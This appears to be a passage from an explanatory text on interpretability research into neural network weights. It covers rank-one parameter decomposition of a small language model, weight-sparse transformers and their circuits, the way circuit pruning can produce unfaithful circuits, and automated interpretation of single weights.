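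Some of the largest virtual weights were useless. After ACETYLCHOLIN, the network should predict the final E, but the strongest direct link from the last token, "IN", favours "utions". That continuation never follows "IN" in the training data, so the link can only make predictions worse, and the network predicts well because other links outweigh it. When Turner and colleagues deleted the 70 percent of virtual weights with the least effect on the output, the loss rose by only about 0.01. But this still left about 99 million, 34 times as many as the network has parameters. Cutting the number to roughly the size of the original network badly damaged its predictions. They suspect that links between better-chosen units would be sparser.

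Researchers have tried to find such units by splitting the weights themselves into parts. They have also trained networks with so few weights that there is much less to untangle.

### Splitting a weight matrix

Parameter decomposition represents a network's weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which are needed on any one input. In the construction that packs many small circuits into one weight matrix, the designers know which term of the sum belongs to each circuit. Parameter decomposition tries to find such terms from the trained weights alone.

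A matrix can be split in many ways, so the method needs a reason to prefer one. Consider

W = [1 1; 1 −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. We can split it by columns, into [1 0; 1 0] and [0 1; 0 −1], or by rows, into [1 1; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 −1]. Suppose only one of the two inputs is active at a time. With the split by columns, one part does all the work and the other multiplies zero. With the split by rows, every input needs both parts. The split by columns is therefore the better description of how the matrix is used, although both add up to the same weights.

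Braun and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. For each input, their method used gradients to estimate each part's contribution, kept a fixed number of the highest-ranked parts, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. It worked on small networks with known mechanisms, but only within a narrow range of settings, and the researcher had to guess in advance how many parts an input needed. Each part also had as many parameters as the whole network, so splitting a 67-million-parameter network into 10,000 parts would take 670 billion numbers.

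Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller by restricting each one to a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ. Such a part reads a single direction v and writes along a single direction u, turning an input x into (v · x)u. For a weight matrix of 768 by 3,072, each part takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. They also replaced the gradient estimates with a direct test, in which they weakened the supposedly unneeded parts by random amounts and checked whether the network still gave the same output.

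This second method recovered the expected mechanisms in all the earlier test networks and in two harder ones on which the first method had failed. The tests included features in superposition and computations spread over several layers. One test is less conclusive because it used the network that seemed to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later traced that network's advantage to its residual connection, so it is uncertain how the network should be divided.

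### Removing parts in every combination

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model and made the test harsher. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ, where Δ is whatever the rank-one parts leave out. The parts may outnumber the matrix's rows and columns, since circuits in superposition can outnumber the dimensions they use.
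2. Train a second network to give each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. The remainder Δ always has importance 0.
3. Multiply each part by a strength between g and 1. A part with importance 1 stays fully on, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.
4. Run the network with these altered matrices and measure how far its predictions move from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.
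5. Adjust the parts and the importances to keep this error small, while penalizing high importances, parts that matter on many inputs, and a large Δ.

Training sets some of the strengths in step 3 at random and others with a search that gradually changes them to make the error as large as possible. This search is new, and it approximates the requirement that the network tolerate the removal of unimportant parts in any combination.

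Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be much easier, but it can hide parts that matter, because the effects of two parts can cancel. Suppose one part raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so if we only removed them together, we would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing either one alone shifts the output by 5, which shows that the output depends on both.

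A decomposition unrelated to the network could pass the easier test. For every training example, someone could invent a part that produces the right output by itself, then add one more part to make the total equal the true weights. Each example would need only its own part. This lookup table fails as soon as some of the other parts stay on. For the same reason, Bushnaq and colleagues expect their method to avoid the splitting that affects dictionaries. If several narrow parts each did the whole job of one mechanism, leaving them on together would make the output too large.

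The penalty on frequently used parts discourages merging separate circuits into one part. If two circuits write along the same direction, their sum is also a single rank-one part, because uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ. When the two circuits are active on different inputs, merging them doesn't increase the number of parts needed on any input. The penalty for a part that is fully important on N positions is proportional to N log₂(1 + N), which grows slightly faster than N. If each circuit matters on 100 positions, the penalty for the merged part is about 15 percent higher than the total for two separate ones.

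### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on a broad collection of English text and code. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at a given position in a text.

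The original network had a loss of 2.71. Removing only the remainder Δ, with every part fully on, gave a loss of 2.72. Keeping just the parts with nonzero importance raised the loss to 2.94, which the original network had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The selected parts therefore account for much of the network's performance, but they leave out a good deal of what it learned late in training.

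Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same network and replaced all four MLPs at once. The parts gave a lower loss than the transcoders for the same number of active units, counted per matrix or per MLP, and for the same number of active parameters. However, the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer, while the parts were trained to preserve the final output. When both kinds of method were trained on the same objectives, the parts no longer clearly did better. They still held up better than the transcoders when tested on a different objective from the one used in training.

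The evidence on splitting is stronger. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many parts available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and accuracy hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all of their latents whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. The stable number removes one sign of arbitrariness that dictionaries have, though it doesn't prove that every run finds the same parts.

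The parts were also about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders. In a version of the word intrusion test that used whole texts, with a language model as the judge, the two methods scored similarly once Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1.

### Computations spread over several heads

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and draws most on the positions whose keys match. Interpretability researchers usually study one head at a time, although a computation can be spread over several. Rank-one parts can extend across all the heads in a layer. If the query matrix is a sum of parts uvᵀ and the key matrix is a sum of parts u′v′ᵀ, the match between position x and an earlier position x′ is a sum over pairs of parts:

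score = Σ (v · x)(u · u′)(v′ · x′).

This leaves out an adjustment for the distance between the positions. Each head uses its own section of u and u′, so one pair of parts can affect every head in the layer.

In the second layer, one pair of parts accounted for most of the attention to recent tokens. Both mattered on more than 96 percent of tokens and had sizable weights in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. The head that attended most strongly to the previous token was therefore one of several that performed this computation together.

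Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mainly when an earlier "it" or "there" supplies a matching key, as in "there is", and it works mostly through two of the six heads. The detector is crude, since an "is" sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Such examples are encouraging because they describe what the network does, including its mistakes, in units that don't follow the division into heads.

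### Six parts or a hundred and fifty

The pronoun example shows how much the size of a circuit depends on the test. After "The princess lost", the network gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction, and found a circuit of six when they removed all the others together. One route carries the subject's gender from "princess" to "lost", and another uses the verb to raise the probability of a pronoun.

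The six parts explain only some of the prediction, because they are enough to raise "her" but don't suppress the computations that favour other words. By themselves they predict "her" with probability 0.895, which is better than the whole network. But when some of the other parts stay on in the most damaging combination, the probability falls below 0.0005. Requiring the circuit to withstand such combinations produced one with 150 parts, and the lowest probability found for it was 0.443.

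The larger circuit is probably the more accurate explanation, though a less attractive one. Nobody has worked out what all 150 parts contribute. Bushnaq and colleagues' graph of the links between them shows only how strongly one part influences another on this sentence. It doesn't give the function that turns one part's value into the next, which the neurons' nonlinear responses carry out and which hasn't been worked out.

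### An edit by hand

If a part of a network does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter "o", so that the network would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, and the network mostly treated colons elsewhere as before.

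Ordinary training worked better than the edit, given enough data. A small correction to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, had fewer side effects at the same level of success. A correction trained on only ten examples did better than the edit on the surrounding text but worse on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues had also picked the task because the network seemed to have parts devoted to emoticons. The edit is evidence that those parts are well separated, but it doesn't show how many others are.

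### How much damage a search can find

The most serious weakness appeared when Bushnaq and colleagues let the search for damaging combinations run longer. The search could weaken only parts that the method had marked as unimportant, and it had to weaken them in the same way for all 128 texts in a batch.

| Steps of the search | KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
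| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A network that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score no more than about 10.8 on this scale. After 320 steps, the altered network does worse than that, so it is confidently wrong. Some combinations of the parts marked as unimportant can ruin the predictions, so the division into important and unimportant parts holds only under milder tests.

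Some failure of this kind may be unavoidable in superposition. Suppose 10,000 unneeded parts each push an output up or down by 0.001 at random. With all of them on, the pushes mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. A search that removes only the parts pushing down leaves about 5,000 upward pushes, which add up to about 5. Even a correct list of circuits could therefore fail a sufficiently thorough search, so Bushnaq and colleagues don't require a list to withstand every search. They think a much better result than theirs is possible, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

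This matters for explaining more than one input at a time. Combining the explanations of two inputs means leaving on, for each input, parts that only the other needs. If those parts can interfere badly, the two explanations can't simply be added together. It is also uncertain how the method will behave on larger networks, since 67 million parameters is tiny for a language model.

### Training with most weights at zero

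Gao and colleagues avoided much of the untangling by training transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, because a neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many circuits. They started with a dense network. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept.

They trained these networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still perform it while everything else was held at its average activity. At the same overall loss, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections in a sparse network as in a dense one.

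The circuit that closes quotations needs only nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that someone might find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Gao and colleagues put the circuit for nested lists to a more demanding test by using it to predict mistakes. One attention head estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the estimate should become too low in a long list. As predicted, the full network omitted the second closing bracket when the list was long enough. It also made the opposite mistake when an earlier comment contained unmatched opening brackets.

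Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. They may use the same averaging method, but different mechanisms can also produce the same mistake.

The separation is only partial. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several neurons that also do other things. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task.

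Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense ones of comparable ability. Making a network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and its circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such networks ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. In the post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao defends training sparse networks as a simple way to be sure that no interference weights remain, though he admits that it comes "at a terrible cost".

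If dense networks gain from letting circuits share weights, training circuits apart should be much less efficient. Finding that it is less efficient doesn't prove that sharing helps, because some of the inefficiency comes from training methods and hardware that suit dense matrices.

### Circuits that pruning invents

Finding a small circuit inside a sparse network still involves a search, which can give misleading results. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar networks on simple English stories. The sparse networks again had smaller circuits than a dense network on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed.

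Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the network had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Since the network had never learned the nonsense rule, the search must have built the circuit from parts that do other things.

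Circuits for real tasks had similar faults. On one task, the original network attended to the name to choose a pronoun, whereas the pruned circuit attended equally to every word. Drori also searched for circuits using only sentences that mention a man and a woman. Many of these circuits failed completely on sentences with two people of the same gender, where the full network was right 81 percent of the time.

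These failures, like the six-part pronoun circuit, came from removing everything else at once. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, which is harsher than holding them at their averages, and suspects that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. They weaken the figure of 16, since a fairer search could change the sizes of sparse and dense circuits by different amounts. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because the circuit correctly predicted errors in the unpruned network.

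### Reading one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes an automatic way to study a single weight without first choosing a task. A program sets the weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the network's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

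The rule has to work on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must undo no more than 25 percent. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all positions. The strictest version of the test requires a reliably good score over ten new samples of text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed:

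| Network | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse network | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense network | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two networks are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the share from 1.5 to 9.6 percent. The drop between the columns is much steeper for the dense networks, where most of the apparently good rules fit chance patterns in one sample.

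Rules for single weights can be more specific than labels for neurons. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' network responds to numbers, but each of its nine input weights has its own rule, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

Most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse networks. Some may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, because nearly all the rules used only a token and its closest neighbours. For the weights that passed, the rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the computation.

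### Does a dense network contain a sparse one?

Gao and colleagues' transformers do some of the same work as dense ones with much better separated circuits, but this doesn't mean that dense transformers contain those circuits. The network that adds numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms doesn't contain the schoolchild's method of carrying digits, even though another network could learn it. Similarly, when researchers prune and retrain an image network, the retraining may create the structure they then find.

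To connect the two kinds of network, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse transformer alongside an existing dense one. Small maps called bridges converted each network's activations into the other's before every attention block and MLP. During training, they also ran hybrids in which one network took over from the other partway through, and required the hybrids' predictions to match the dense network's.

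They then changed a channel in the sparse network that records whether a quotation began with a single or a double mark. When the bridge carried this change to the dense network, the probability of the wrong closing mark rose steeply. A similar change to the variable for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense network therefore has directions that correspond to these two variables. But training pushed the sparse network to match the dense one, and the two networks could use the same variable but compute it differently. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

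Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead start from the dense weights and approximate each matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zero. Each unit between A and B is a rank-one part, as in parameter decomposition, but here the sparsity is in its connections, so it reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs. The method doesn't require that only a few units matter for each example.

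Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the smallest GPT-2 in this way, which left about a third as many nonzero weights. The loss was 3.90 because small errors in each layer added up. Retraining the remaining values without adding connections lowered it to 3.44. A network trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. The retrained network also gave usable circuits on all four tasks they tried, while the network trained sparse gave them on two.

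Obtaining a sparse network this way takes much less compute, but the result is far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. It is also weaker evidence about GPT-2 itself, because the retraining rewarded good predictions of text rather than agreement with GPT-2's own computations, and so could have changed how the network reaches its answers.

The approximation isn't unique either. In a test on one matrix with 75 percent of the weights removed, fitting the weights directly gave a relative error of 0.37. Fitting the outputs on real activations gave a larger error in the weights, 0.42, but preserved the network's predictions better. Both versions are sparse, and sparsity alone is no reason to regard either as the structure GPT-2 learned. Yan and colleagues also found that their units can interact through the neurons' nonlinear responses, and caution against assuming that every unit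 is independent or has a single meaning.

Parameter decomposition has an advantage here because its parts and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights, so removing a part tests the dense network we wanted to understand. Having to match those weights also explains why its results look less tidy than those of sparse training, with 150 parts for one pronoun and large errors under a long search.

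Dense networks may still be easier to read than the comparison with sparse ones suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could describe a language model's computations about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder latents, and they used the neurons to trace circuits. Matching sparse autoencoders is a limited achievement, since they split and absorb features. But the result suggests that some of the apparent entanglement comes from the units researchers choose, and that a learned dictionary isn't always better than the network's own neurons.
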